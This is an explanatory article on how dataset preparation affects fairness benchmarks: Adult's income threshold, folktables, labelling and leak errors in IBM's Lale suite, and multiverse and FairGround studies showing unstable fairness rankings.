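*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compares Adult's 50,000-dollar threshold with US incomes in 1994. The median income was 26,000 dollars, and about 76% of people earned less than 50,000. The share was 88% among Black people and 89% among women. The favourable label is therefore uncommon overall and even less common in two of the groups that fairness researchers most want to study.

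As a result, a logistic regression trained on Adult is more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than for all people (85%), whereas classifiers often do worse for historically disadvantaged groups. The figure for women is less impressive than it looks, because predicting a low income for every woman would already be right about 89% of the time.

Adult contains only the labels, so Ding and colleagues had to recover the original incomes to change the threshold. UCI's notes mention a "1994 Census database" without naming the survey, and the one Ding and colleagues settled on has more than 400 candidate variables. For each column of Adult in turn, they translated a candidate variable's codes into Adult's. With two exceptions, they accepted the variable only if every row of Adult had an exact match on it and all the earlier ones. They matched 13 of the 15 columns exactly. Their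 reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult's 48,842, probably because they found no match for the survey weight and so couldn't apply that part of Becker's selection.

They then relabelled the reconstructed table with thresholds from 6,000 to 70,000 dollars. At each threshold they trained a classifier made of many decision trees and tested three interventions aimed at demographic parity, one for each place where an intervention can act:

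- Learning fair representations changes the training data. It re-encodes each person's features so that the groups receive similar predictions while the new features keep as much of the original information as possible.
- A "reductions" method changes the training. It converts the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary classification problems with different weights on the examples.
- The group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues change the predictions.

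All three methods reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near 25,000 dollars than near 50,000. Tests of the second and third methods with equal opportunity as the goal gave very similar results.

The income threshold may matter because it changes the gap between the groups' base rates. Suppose that two groups are equally large and a classifier makes no mistakes. Giving both groups the same rate of favourable predictions would require some wrong predictions, and accuracy would fall by at least half the gap between the base rates. In an invented example, if 65% of men and 35% of women earn more than a low threshold, parity lowers accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. If 30% and 11% earn more than a high threshold, the minimum loss is 9.5 points. The gap must shrink towards either end of the income scale, where nearly everyone has the same label, so an intervention tested only on Adult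 may appear to reduce accuracy less than it would at a threshold near the median.

The threshold also changed how the fairness measures relate to each other. When the reductions method enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the threshold rose. At the highest thresholds, so few people had the favourable label that the confidence intervals for this gap became very wide, and Ding and colleagues could hardly compare the methods on it. The experiment used one table and one underlying classifier, but only the threshold changed, so the differences can't be due to the choice of people or features.

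### Folktables and its thresholds

Ding and colleagues also released *folktables*, a Python package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. It comes with five tasks. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common label in the 2018 national data.

| Task | Label 1 | People included | Accuracy of a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
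| ACSIncome | Income above 50,000 dollars | Workers over 16 | 63.1% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below 30,000 dollars | 70.2% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Young adults up to 35 | 73.6% |
| ACSEmployment | Employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 56.7% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Employed people over 16 | 56.3% |

Restricting who is included changes the base rate much as moving a threshold does. ACSMobility includes only young adults because over 90% of the general population live at the same address as a year earlier, which would make the task too easy. The restriction makes the labels more even. The 20-minute threshold in ACSTravelTime is the national median travel time.

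ACSIncome keeps the 50,000-dollar threshold so that it can replace Adult, but that sum was worth less in 2018 than in 1994. About 37% of people in ACSIncome have the rarer label, presumably the one for high incomes, compared with about a quarter in Adult. The package includes the actual incomes, which Adult does not, so users can easily set another threshold. Fairlearn returns ACSIncome with incomes instead of labels and leaves the choice of threshold to the user. A paper that names only "ACSIncome" may therefore have used any threshold. Angelozzi and Arcolezi, for example, used the median income in Utah.

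The package covers 50 states and Puerto Rico for five years, which makes 255 tables per task. Ding and colleagues used these to test whether results carry over across populations. On ACSIncome, the same intervention had very different effects on accuracy and demographic parity in different states. Training a classifier in one state and testing it in another could raise or lower either measure. Fairness measures were more stable from year to year than accuracy. Larger tables did not necessarily have smaller fairness gaps.

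### Thresholds that don't match their descriptions

A threshold in published code can differ from the one in the documentation. Hirzel and Feffer's suite, part of IBM's Lale library, includes the maths and Portuguese grades from Student Performance, which are out of 20. Lale's documentation describes both targets as a final grade of at least 10, and both functions name the new column *g3_ge_10* ("ge" means "greater than or equal to"). However, the code uses a threshold of 10 for Portuguese but 12 for maths.

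A pupil with a grade of 10 or 11 therefore has the favourable label in Portuguese and the unfavourable one in maths. The column name suggests that this difference is a mistake. Both the stable and the development versions of Lale's documentation still had the discrepancy in June 2026. The notes give a disparate impact of 0.894 for maths but do not make clear which of the two thresholds was used to calculate it.

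A similar error affects a table of ratings given to teaching assistants, where 1 is low, 2 is medium and 3 is high. IBM's Lale library treats 3 as favourable by default. If the user asks it to convert only the labels, it marks 2 as favourable instead, so medium ratings count as good outcomes and high ratings as bad. The programmers probably reused a line from the full preprocessing option, in which the loader appears to renumber the ratings from 0.

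Targets with several categories raise the same problem, though they involve no numerical threshold. In the nursery table, Lale labels "special priority" as favourable and the other four outcomes as unfavourable. For a table with columns on rent and family income, the uploader relabelled the most common class as "P" for positive and all the others as "N", according to the description on OpenML. This rule depends only on class frequency, so the labels need not correspond to any decision about the people in the table.

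### Which label is favourable

For Bank Marketing, Cortez and Moro set the classification goal at UCI as predicting whether a customer will take out a term deposit, "yes" or "no". OpenML's copy uses the codes 1 and 2. The entry has no key to these codes, and the description by Cortez and Moro still lists "yes" and "no".

Lale marks 1 as favourable. That code very probably means "no", though most people would read it as "subscribed". The two classes have 39,922 and 5,289 rows, and the larger must be "no" because most sales calls fail. Numbering the answers alphabetically from 1 would also make "no" 1. Counting the rows coded 1 would show which answer it stands for.

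Other toolkits use the words "yes" and "no" instead of OpenML's codes. AIF360's older loading class marks "yes" as favourable. A newer AIF360 function downloads the OpenML copy and returns "yes" and "no", so its programmers must have translated the codes. Fairlearn also returns "yes" for customers who subscribed. A researcher who loads the data through Lale and one who loads it through AIF360 are therefore probably working with opposite favourable labels.

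Lale's notes give a disparate impact of 0.84 for this table, with customers aged 25 or over as the reference group. If 1 means "no", about 88% of that group are labelled 1, and the ratio implies that about 74% of younger customers are. Younger customers would then have subscribed roughly twice as often as older ones.

An invented example with similar rates shows the effect of the reversal. Each age group has 1,000 customers, and 240 of the younger and 120 of the older customers subscribed. The classifier also predicts "yes" for 240 younger and 120 older customers, and is right about 180 of those younger customers and 60 of those older ones. Older customers are the reference group.

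| | "Yes" is favourable | "No" is favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions, younger | 24% | 76% |
| Favourable predictions, older | 12% | 88% |
| Disparate impact | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| True positive rate, younger | 180/240 = 0.75 | 700/760 = 0.92 |
| True positive rate, older | 60/120 = 0.50 | 820/880 = 0.93 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| False positive rate, younger | 60/760 = 0.08 | 60/240 = 0.25 |
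| False positive rate, older | 60/880 = 0.07 | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Changing the favourable label from "yes" to "no" makes younger customers look disadvantaged instead of older ones. The equal opportunity difference almost vanishes because it now covers the people who didn't subscribe, whom the classifier treats nearly alike across age groups. Equalized odds stays the same because it covers both subscribers and non-subscribers. The demographic parity difference also stays the same.

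The reversal can also change whether a table passes the common 0.8 threshold. Hirzel and Feffer report a symmetric disparate impact, which inverts any ratio above 1. In the example, this measure is 0.50 with "yes" and 0.86 with "no", so the same predictions pass only with "no".

Interventions that work in only one direction are also affected. If "yes" is the favourable label and older customers are the reference group, a method that gives extra favourable predictions to the unprivileged group would raise the younger customers' rate above 24% and widen the gap. These settings are the defaults in the older AIF360 class.

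The right choice of label depends on what the bank does with a prediction. A subscription is a success for the bank, but a customer who dislikes sales calls may prefer to be in the group the bank doesn't call. Lale's notes don't make this argument, so "no" was probably not a deliberate choice.

The MEPS tables of medical care have a similar ambiguity. Lale adds up five counts, including visits to doctors, nights in hospital and days of care at home, and labels a total of 10 or more as favourable. This label makes sense only if someone uses the prediction to offer patients extra help, because needing that much care is not a good outcome in itself. In folktables, a program that always treated 1 as favourable would make a long commute the good outcome in ACSTravelTime.

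### Missing values and encodings

Researchers also have to decide how to prepare the features, starting with what to do about incomplete rows. For Adult, the newer loading function in AIF360 drops rows with missing values by default. Lale's function keeps them, and fills in the missing values if the user turns preprocessing on. The two functions therefore return different sets of people by default, although both load a table called "adult".

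Dropping rows with missing values can also remove most of the Bank Marketing table. Unlike OpenML, AIF360's newer function evidently treats the answer "unknown" as a missing value. It keeps these rows by default, but if the user drops them, only 7,842 of the 45,211 rows remain. The main cause is probably the column for the result of the previous campaign, which would be unknown for anyone the bank hadn't called before. If so, the remaining rows would cover only people who had received an earlier sales call.

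Lale applies ProPublica's filters to COMPAS even when the user asks for no preprocessing. These filters remove, among others, people whose screening took place more than 30 days before or after the arrest. With preprocessing on, Lale's function for violent reoffending also removes everyone who isn't recorded as African-American or Caucasian, and five more rows are lost because of missing data. IBM's programmers mention the resulting warning in a comment and say it is "unclear how to resolve at the moment".

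Errors in this kind of code are easy to miss. One of Lale's functions sorts jail stays into three categories: up to a week, up to three months, and longer. The first category ends at 7 days and the second starts above 8, so a stay of exactly 8 days counts as more than three months. The mistake does no harm in Lale, because the function later discards the column. But IBM's programmers adapted this code from another team's published notebook, and anyone who used it and kept the column would misclassify those stays.

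Categories also need converting to numbers. The usual method, which adds a yes-or-no column for every value, works badly for names because in the *Titanic* table it would add a column for nearly every passenger. Lale drops names, tickets, cabins and destinations to avoid this, but only if the user turns preprocessing on. With preprocessing off, its COMPAS function removes only the target from the features, so the defendants' names apparently stay in as well.

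The alternative is to number the categories, which imposes an order on them. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, found that this can favour one type of classifier. In an OpenML table about electricity, storing the date as a plain number helped methods based on decision trees more than neural networks. When they treated the dates as categories, all the methods performed almost perfectly. Their experiments did not involve fairness, but a fairness intervention is also used with a classifier, so the same choice could improve or worsen its results.

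Sometimes the encoding happened before the upload. For example, the version of Adult that IBM's documentation links to has five age codes. But the general loader in Lale downloads a file whose number is close to those of other files uploaded in 2015, the year of the second version. This suggests that the loader uses the second version, so users of the suite probably get real ages and the link is probably out of date.

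A researcher must also decide whether the classifier may use the sensitive attribute itself. Lale leaves it among the features. Simson and colleagues left it out of their own experiments on Bank Marketing and used all the other columns. Dropping it doesn't remove all the information about the groups. In Communities and Crime, Lale replaces the Black share of residents with a yes-or-no column but doesn't single out columns on other racial groups for removal.

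### Columns that give away the answer

Some columns contain information that nobody would have when making the prediction, which is called a target leak. Call length in Bank Marketing is a clear case, because the bank can't know it before calling, and a customer who agrees to open an account probably stays on the line longer. AIF360's newer function drops this column by default, which leaves 15 features. Its older class drops no columns, and Lale keeps all 16.

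In a test-server copy of Cortez and Moro's bank entry, which points to the same data file as the original, OpenML's list of columns to ignore is empty. Tschalzev and colleagues found that these lists are missing or incomplete for many OpenML datasets. Researchers who download tables in bulk then have to spot leaking columns themselves, and sometimes miss them.

As evidence, Tschalzev and colleagues list six leaks in a popular benchmark of 45 datasets drawn from OpenML. Earlier researchers had found three of them. In all six, the benchmark's makers had kept a column too closely related to the target, or had picked the wrong target:

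| Dataset | Leak | After removing it |
|---|---|---|
| New York taxi rides | The total fare includes the tip, which is the target | Usable, with other problems |
| Sulfur | A second target is among the features | Usable |
| Soil measurements | Wrong column chosen as the target | Results still look suspicious |
| Graphics processor speeds | Three other targets are among the features | Nothing left to learn |
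| Brazilian houses | Rent, tax and insurance are parts of the total to be predicted | Usable |
| Medical charges | Every remaining feature is part of the target | No features left |

OpenML's description of the taxi data includes a recommendation to remove the total fare, but only in free text, which a program that collects datasets automatically won't act on. Every leak made all the tested methods look better than they were, and several changed which method ranked first. None of the six is a standard fairness dataset, so they don't show how common leaks are in fairness research.

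Hirzel and Feffer's suite also contains several likely leaks. The target in their COMPAS tables is whether someone reoffended within two years. Lale's function removes that column but leaves *is_recid*, which, judging by its name, records whether the person ever reoffended. Someone who never reoffended can't have done so within two years, so *is_recid* reveals the label for all of those people. It may not reveal the label for the rest, since a person could reoffend in the third year, but a column with the date of the new offence would.

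This could explain the perfect scores that Hirzel and Feffer attribute to overfitting. They used five-fold cross-validation, which scores a model only on rows held out from training. Overfitting means learning details of the training rows that don't hold for new ones, so it normally lowers those scores. A perfect score therefore suggests a leak or a very easy target.

COMPAS is a plausible candidate. For tables with more than 32 columns, their example procedure keeps only the 32 most useful for predicting the target. COMPAS has 51 features, and *is_recid* would almost certainly be among those kept. However, the paper doesn't name the datasets with perfect scores in its text, and there are other candidates:

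- The speed dating table includes columns on the participants' decisions, which presumably determine whether there was a match. Lale drops them only with preprocessing on.
- The law school table apparently includes the grade average from which its target was made.
- In *ricci*, which covers a fire department's promotion exams, the exam scores may determine who was promoted. That would not be a leak, because the department had the scores when it decided.

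Rerunning the experiment without the suspect columns would show which explanation is right. The result would also matter for any comparison that has used the suite with default settings.

Whether a column is a leak can depend on when someone would make the prediction. Lale returns the features of Student Performance unchanged, including grades from the first and second periods of the year. The description of another copy on OpenML warns that these grades correlate strongly with the final one, and that predicting without them is harder but much more useful. A teacher trying to predict in spring which students may fail could reasonably use them, but a school that offers help in the autumn doesn't have them yet. Researchers need to state which situation they mean, especially as the earlier grades may also differ between groups.

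Tschalzev and colleagues suggest looking closely at any dataset on which every method is nearly perfect. This simple check would catch the leak in the law school table but could miss a weaker one, such as the length of a call, because the results would look good rather than nearly perfect.

### How much of this reaches the published paper

Readers could allow for all these choices if papers described them. To find out how often they do, Simson and colleagues examined 262 experiments, each pairing one paper with one dataset, from the fairness literature up to 2021. They graded the information on the target, the features and the sensitive attributes as "yes" if it was enough to reconstruct the choice, "guessable" if someone who knew the dataset could make a reasonable guess, and "no" otherwise.

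The target could not be established in 41 experiments (16%), and the sensitive attributes were unclear in 23 (9%). The features were the worst documented. In 98 experiments there was too little information to reconstruct them, and in another 34 a reader would have to guess, for a total of 132, or about half.

Source code could have filled many of these gaps, but it was available for only 108 of 280 experiments (39%). The total is larger here because it includes 18 experiments that didn't fit the usual pattern of predicting a target from features. Simson and colleagues searched the internet for code when a paper didn't link to any. They didn't count code that implemented a new method without reproducing the paper's experiments, since it wouldn't show how the researchers had prepared the data.

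Reporting is probably worse than these figures suggest, because the grades covered which columns a paper used but not how it treated missing values or encoded categories. A paper could get "yes" on all three counts and still leave readers unsure whether it used 45,211 bank customers or 7,842. Researchers can also misreport a detail without knowing it. Someone who loaded the maths grades through Lale and copied its description would report a threshold of 10 when they had used 12.

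## What happens when one dataset is prepared in different ways

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson and colleagues tested whether every reasonable way of preparing the Bank Marketing dataset gives the same ranking of methods. If it did, leaving out details of the preparation would be harmless.

### The Bank Marketing experiment

They recorded which variant of the table each of nine papers used, which sensitive attribute it chose and how it divided that attribute into groups. The papers used two of the four files at UCI. Their sensitive attributes were age, job and marital status, and one paper used both age and job. In total, the nine papers prepared the data in seven different ways. The true number is probably higher, because this count ignores differences in the other features.

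Simson and colleagues then prepared the data in all seven ways and trained 13 models on each version. Twelve were default configurations from AutoGluon, a program that trains standard classifiers automatically, and the thirteenth was a logistic regression. The models predicted whether a customer would subscribe, using every column except the sensitive ones. The researchers averaged each model's F1 and equalized odds difference over ten random splits. Their formula for equalized odds difference, like FairGround's, uses only true positive rates, so it measures the equal opportunity difference.

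They ranked the models within each preparation, once by F1 and once by fairness, and used Spearman's correlation to see how well the rankings agreed. For n models without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. The following invented example has four methods:

| Method | Rank in preparation 1 | Rank in preparation 2 | d | d² |
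|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60 ÷ 60 = 0, which means the first ranking does not predict the second. The second-best method has become the worst, and the third-best has become the best.

In the Bank Marketing experiment, the correlation between preparations averaged 0.747 for F1 and 0.04 for equalized odds difference. Some of the fairness correlations were negative. In one run, the second-fairest model under one preparation was the second least fair under another. Someone choosing a model by F1 would therefore choose similarly under most of the preparations, but someone choosing by fairness would not.

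The high correlation for F1 partly results from the study design. The models never receive age, so two preparations that differ only in where they divide age have the same features and target. They should therefore produce almost identical models and F1 rankings. Their fairness rankings can still differ because the two preparations sort the same predictions into different age groups.

The models were also close together in fairness. On average, the fairest and least fair of the 13 models in a preparation differed by 0.10 in equalized odds difference. Neighbours in the ranking were therefore less than 0.01 apart on average, so small changes could reorder them. The average spread in F1 was twice as wide.

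### The same test with fairness interventions

None of the 13 models included a fairness intervention. Simson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, described mainly in their appendix, that used the seven versions of Bank Marketing to rerun a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues. They used the original list of algorithms, most of which are fairness interventions, including Disparate Impact Remover. They also kept the original measures, accuracy and disparate impact.

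The fairness rankings were again unstable. A version of disparate impact that doesn't reduce the attribute to two groups gave similar and even more varied results. Simson and colleagues don't report an average correlation for this experiment, so we can't compare how unstable these rankings were with those for ordinary classifiers, where the average correlation was 0.04. This experiment is still more relevant to anyone comparing interventions, although it used only one dataset.

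### What the design cannot separate

The seven preparations differ in the kind of fairness they test, as well as in their rows and features. Changing the sensitive attribute from age to marital status changes what is being tested, because a model can treat age groups alike while treating married and single people differently. A low correlation between the rankings for those two attributes may therefore reflect a real difference between the two kinds of fairness. Changing the sensitive attribute also changes the features, because the researchers withhold whichever column is sensitive. Changing the variant alters both the rows and the features.

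The average of 0.04 covers all 21 pairs of the seven preparations. An experiment that changed one choice at a time would show how much of the disagreement comes from the age cut-off, the kind of detail papers treat as minor. It would also help to know how well two rankings agree when only the random split differs. Averaging over ten splits reduces the noise from random splitting, but Simson and colleagues don't report how much remains.

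The finding is therefore more useful as a warning to readers than as an estimate of the effect of preprocessing. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, a claim that one model is the fairest "on Bank Marketing" means little unless readers know which protected attribute and groups were used.

### Why fairness rankings move

A change of groups can reverse a fairness ranking without changing a single prediction. Suppose that 1,100 customers in a test set subscribed, and that two models correctly predict the following numbers of them:

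| Age | Subscribers | Found by model A | Found by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 50 | 25 (50%) | 40 (80%) |
| 25 to 59 | 900 | 450 (50%) | 450 (50%) |
| 60 or over | 150 | 120 (80%) | 75 (50%) |

The choice of age groups can change which of two models has the smaller gap in true positive rates. When customers under 25 are compared with everyone else, model A's rates are 50% and 54%, a gap of 4 points, while model B's are 80% and 50%, a gap of 30. When customers aged 25 to 59 are compared with everyone younger or older, the gap is 22.5 points for model A and 7.5 for model B. Lale uses the first division, and some of the nine papers use the second.

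Small samples make the problem worse. The youngest group's true positive rate depends on 50 people, so if the rate is 50%, its standard error is about 7 percentage points. That is most of the average gap between the fairest and the least fair model in the Bank Marketing experiment. Some, but not all, of this error cancels out when two models are evaluated on the same test set.

Demographic parity difference also counts the people who didn't subscribe. If the example had 250 customers under 25 and a model predicted "yes" for 20% of them, the standard error of that rate would be about 2.5 percentage points. Simson and colleagues found that rankings by demographic parity difference were steadier than those by equalized odds difference, though still unstable, and they give the same explanation.

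Redefining the groups in a dataset also changes their base rates. In *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) analyse an extreme case in which a classifier's only feature is the base rate of each person's group. It predicts the favourable label when that rate is above 50%. If two groups have base rates of 45% and 49%, nobody receives a favourable prediction and the equal opportunity difference is 0. If a different cut-off between the groups raises the second rate to 51%, everyone in that group receives a favourable prediction and the difference rises to 1. Classifiers with more features react less sharply, but a small change in the data can still push their predictions across a threshold.

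### Running every combination of choices

The Bank Marketing experiment covers only preparations that someone had published. A multiverse analysis goes further by listing the plausible options for each decision and running every combination. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, in response to doubts about whether findings in their field could be reproduced. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, call each combination a universe. With d decisions that have o₁, o₂, …, o_d options, the number of universes is:

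o₁ × o₂ × … × o_d

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to ACSPublicCoverage, the folktables task about public health insurance. Race was the sensitive attribute, and they varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Withhold race, sex, both or neither from the classifier | 4 |
| Drop some racial groups from the training data | 5 |
| Rescale numerical columns | 2 |
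| Divide age into bands | 4 |
| Divide income into bands | 4 |
| Encode ordered categories as one number or several columns | 2 |
| Type of classifier | 4 |
| Stratify the split by label, race, both or neither | 4 |
| Cut-off that turns scores into predictions | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 universes. Under Fairlearn's definition, their equalized odds differences covered the whole possible range, from 0 to 1. F1 scores ranged from 0 to 0.598, but most models had similar values. The correlation between F1 and the fairness score was 0.149, so models that predicted about equally well could differ greatly in fairness.

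The ends of the fairness range are less informative than they look. The study kept nine racial categories separate and measured fairness as the largest gap between any two. The smallest category made up about 0.01% of the data, so a handful of people could produce a difference of 1. At the other end, F1 fell as low as 0, so some of the perfect fairness scores may come from models that give everyone the same prediction.

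### Which choices mattered most

Simson and colleagues used functional analysis of variance to find the most influential decisions. They trained a random forest to predict the fairness score from the decisions, then divided the variation in the score among the decisions and their interactions. Stratification accounted for 37.5% of the variation, its interaction with the cut-off for 31.3%, and the cut-off alone for 8.1%. No other single decision or interaction reached 1%.

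The choice of split could reverse the conclusion about a cut-off. A cut-off tied to the lowest-scoring 10% of people gave the least fair models on average when the split was stratified by label, but the fairest under the other three kinds of split.

Rescaling, banding and dropping racial groups from the training data therefore mattered little here, so these results support worries about preprocessing less than the range from 0 to 1 suggests. Stratification may have had a large effect simply because the four ways of stratifying produce different test sets, and the score could change a lot depending on where the few members of the smallest groups end up. Five repetitions with other random seeds gave very similar importance values, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because an importance value measures how much a decision matters, not which option is fairer.

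The importance values also depend on the forest. Rewolinski and colleagues built an example with three yes-or-no decisions. Changing either of the first two always moved accuracy by 5 points, up or down depending on the other, while changing the third moved it by 4. Functional analysis of variance wrongly ranked the third decision highest, even with interactions included. Their alternative, DECIDE, doesn't use a forest. It measures the spread of results among universes that differ in only one decision, then averages that spread over all the other choices.

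They didn't reanalyse the fairness data, so it is unclear whether the ranking of decisions would change. On a well-known psychology multiverse with five decisions, the two methods gave the same order. The example with an error has only eight universes, and a forest trained on 61,440 has much more data. The top of the fairness study's ranking would therefore probably stay the same, but the order of the many small effects is doubtful. Simson and colleagues had already found that a 1% sample of the universes was enough to identify the main effects, but that the small ones were hard to rank from a sample.

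A later multiverse analysis suggests that the influential decisions vary with the task and the measure. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, ran 900 pipelines that predict long-term unemployment from German administrative records. Each model gave one label, or several when the prediction was uncertain, and the researchers calibrated it so that about 90% of these answers would include the true label. The type of classifier accounted for 31% of the variation in the average number of labels, and rescaling, which had hardly mattered in the insurance study, accounted for 19%.

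The share of answers that included the truth varied much more between pipelines for non-German job seekers than for job seekers overall. The median share was 88.6% for non-German women and 92.7% for non-German men. Combining the two groups hid this difference, because their joint median was 91.1%, close to the overall figure. Broden and colleagues studied uncertainty and didn't compare fairness interventions, so their work extends the earlier study but doesn't replicate it.

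### Imputation and encoding

Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022) studied a single preprocessing step, imputation (filling in missing values), in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*. They point out that the usual reference datasets don't reflect how often real data has gaps. Their experiments showed that the choice of imputation strategy is an important factor in fairness.

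If one group has more missing values, dropping incomplete rows removes more of its members and leaves the classifier with less data on that group. Filling in the missing values keeps these people but changes their data. Suppose the median income is 20,000 dollars in one group and 30,000 in the whole table. Using the overall median for everyone with a missing income makes many people in the poorer group look richer than they are. The size of the effect must depend on how many rows are incomplete. Few are in Adult, but most are in Bank Marketing if "unknown" counts as missing.

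Mougan and colleagues compared two ways of encoding a sensitive attribute as a feature. One-hot encoding, the usual method, creates a yes-or-no column for each category, while target encoding replaces each category with the average label of its members in the training data. Their illustration uses five people from COMPAS, including one African-American defendant with label 1, one Hispanic defendant with label 0, and three Caucasian defendants, one of whom has label 1. Target encoding gives these groups the values 1, 0 and 1/3, so the encoded values for the first two people are the same as their labels.

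As with any group's rate, the encoded values are least reliable for the smallest groups. A common remedy is smoothing:

smoothed value = λ × category average + (1 − λ) × overall average

The weight λ grows with the size of the category, so a tiny group gets a value close to the overall average. In tests on two real datasets, Mougan and colleagues found that suitable smoothing or added random noise could address the unfairness caused by target encoding, with a marginal loss of accuracy. Combining several sensitive attributes into one feature could worsen discrimination, because it creates smaller groups. These results apply to comparisons that keep the sensitive attribute among the features, as Lale does by default, but not to the Bank Marketing experiment, which withheld it.

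Giving every method the same preparation can favour some methods over others. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used one preparation for all the interventions they tested on synthetic data generated with a privacy guarantee. In these tests, Disparate Impact Remover did consistently worse than Reweighing, which weights the training rows so that label and group become statistically independent. Angelozzi and Arcolezi connect Disparate Impact Remover's weak results to the uniform preparation, and note that the method can be effective when its conditions are met.

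Results can also depend on when researchers measure fairness. In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) scored four pre-processing interventions on the changed data before training a classifier. In Adult, Reweighing raised disparate impact from 0.36 to 1, while Disparate Impact Remover left it at 0.36. Disparate Impact Remover could not have improved this score, because it changes only features, and disparate impact at this stage depends only on labels and groups. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the method has limited effect by itself, but this score cannot show how well it works once someone trains a classifier.

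### Selective reporting

If preparations give different rankings, a researcher can try several and publish the most flattering. Suppose that four methods are equally good and that each of seven preparations ranks them at random, independently of the others. The chance that a given method comes first at least once is:

1 − (3/4)⁷ ≈ 0.87

With 13 methods, the chance is still about 43%. Real rankings aren't fully independent, but with an average correlation of 0.04, fairness rankings on Bank Marketing may be close to independent.

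The second part of *One Model Many Scores* shows that evaluation choices made after training can also change a model's fairness score. Simson and colleagues scored each of the 61,440 models in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They compared either all racial groups with one another or white people with everyone else, kept or removed small groups, and used seven test populations, such as everyone, US citizens only or residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest equalized odds differences were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

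The spread would be narrower with larger samples and stricter rules, because some of these evaluations are poor and local test populations contain very few people from small groups. But researchers do use such shortcuts. For example, COMPAS covers a single county, and most papers that use it drop or merge racial groups. An author could defend each choice separately, and the reader would see only the final score.

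Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until it produces a statistically significant result. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use the term "d-hacking" for a related problem that can occur without any intent to deceive. Someone who searches many models for the least discriminatory one may pick a model that looks fair in the available data but isn't fair to the people it is later used on. The same could happen to a researcher who keeps adjusting how the data is prepared until a new intervention works.

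These studies show that selective reporting is possible, but they don't measure how common it is. Readers would struggle to detect it, since about half of published experiments don't document their features well enough to reconstruct them. A multiverse analysis can expose it if authors publish every score, and the 28 evaluations take little computation because they need no retraining. However, Simson and colleagues warn that someone could also use the same software to find the most favourable score.

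## What happens when the set of datasets changes

The Bank Marketing experiment varied the preparation of one dataset. In the FairGround experiment, Simson and colleagues instead gave 44 tables the same default preparation and compared how seven interventions performed on each. The results varied widely, as they had in two older comparisons. Some of this variation comes from the datasets, but other researchers have blamed untuned classifiers, chance differences between training runs, and comparisons between methods that stop at different levels of fairness.

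### The FairGround experiment

Two of the seven interventions, Disparate Impact Remover and Learning Fair Representations (LFR), change the training data. Four others, Adversarial Debiasing, Grid Search Reduction, the Meta-Algorithm and GerryFair, change how the model is trained, and the seventh changes the predictions. Grid Search Reduction, a version of the reductions method, trains models with many different weights on the examples and keeps the best one. The Meta-Algorithm trains a classifier under whichever fairness constraint the user picks. GerryFair searches for subgroups that the classifier treats worse and corrects for them.

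Across 5,440 models trained on 136 scenarios, F1, demographic parity difference and equalized odds difference each spanned the full range from 0 to 1, and balanced accuracy ranged from about 0.2 to 1. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so a score of 0.2 suggests that training failed or that the test set was very small. The smallest table, *ricci*, has 118 rows.

Many interventions changed a score by no more than 0.01 compared with the baseline, and Simson and colleagues describe the methods as ineffective in these cases. When the change was larger, a smaller gap between groups often came with less accurate predictions.

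No method did best in every scenario. LFR, Grid Search Reduction and Adversarial Debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios. The many tiny changes must explain part of this variation, since another split could easily reverse the order of methods that differ by a few thousandths.

Some runs produced no result. LFR sometimes failed to converge, or its rebalancing left only one label in the data, which gave a classifier nothing to learn. Other runs ran out of time. Simson and colleagues repeated the failed runs with fewer running at once, and allowed up to five hours in the last round. Failures matter for a ranking because a method that fails on difficult datasets could still average well over the easy ones.

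### Which methods ever come first

Simson and colleagues also checked whether each method is ever the best in a given collection of datasets. They did this for FairGround's own collections and for those of other comparisons and toolkits, using the closest matching scenarios in FairGround. In the table below, "both" means that a method came first at least once on each of two metrics, equalized odds difference and demographic parity difference. "EO" means that it came first only on equalized odds difference, and "DP" only on demographic parity difference.

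| Intervention | All 44 datasets | FairGround's small open collection (5) | ABCFair (5) | AIF360 (7) | Friedler and colleagues (5) | Adult, COMPAS and German Credit (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate Impact Remover | EO | Both | Both | DP | Both | Never |
| LFR | Both | Both | Never | Both | Both | Both |
| Grid Search Reduction | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Adversarial Debiasing | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
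| Meta-Algorithm | Both | DP | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| GerryFair | Both | Both | Both | Both | Never | Never |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Both | Both | Both | Never | Never | Never |

On the three standard datasets, Disparate Impact Remover, GerryFair and calibrated equalized odds never come first. Someone who tested only on those datasets might conclude that these methods are never the best choice. Across all 44 datasets, each of the seven methods comes first on at least one measure.

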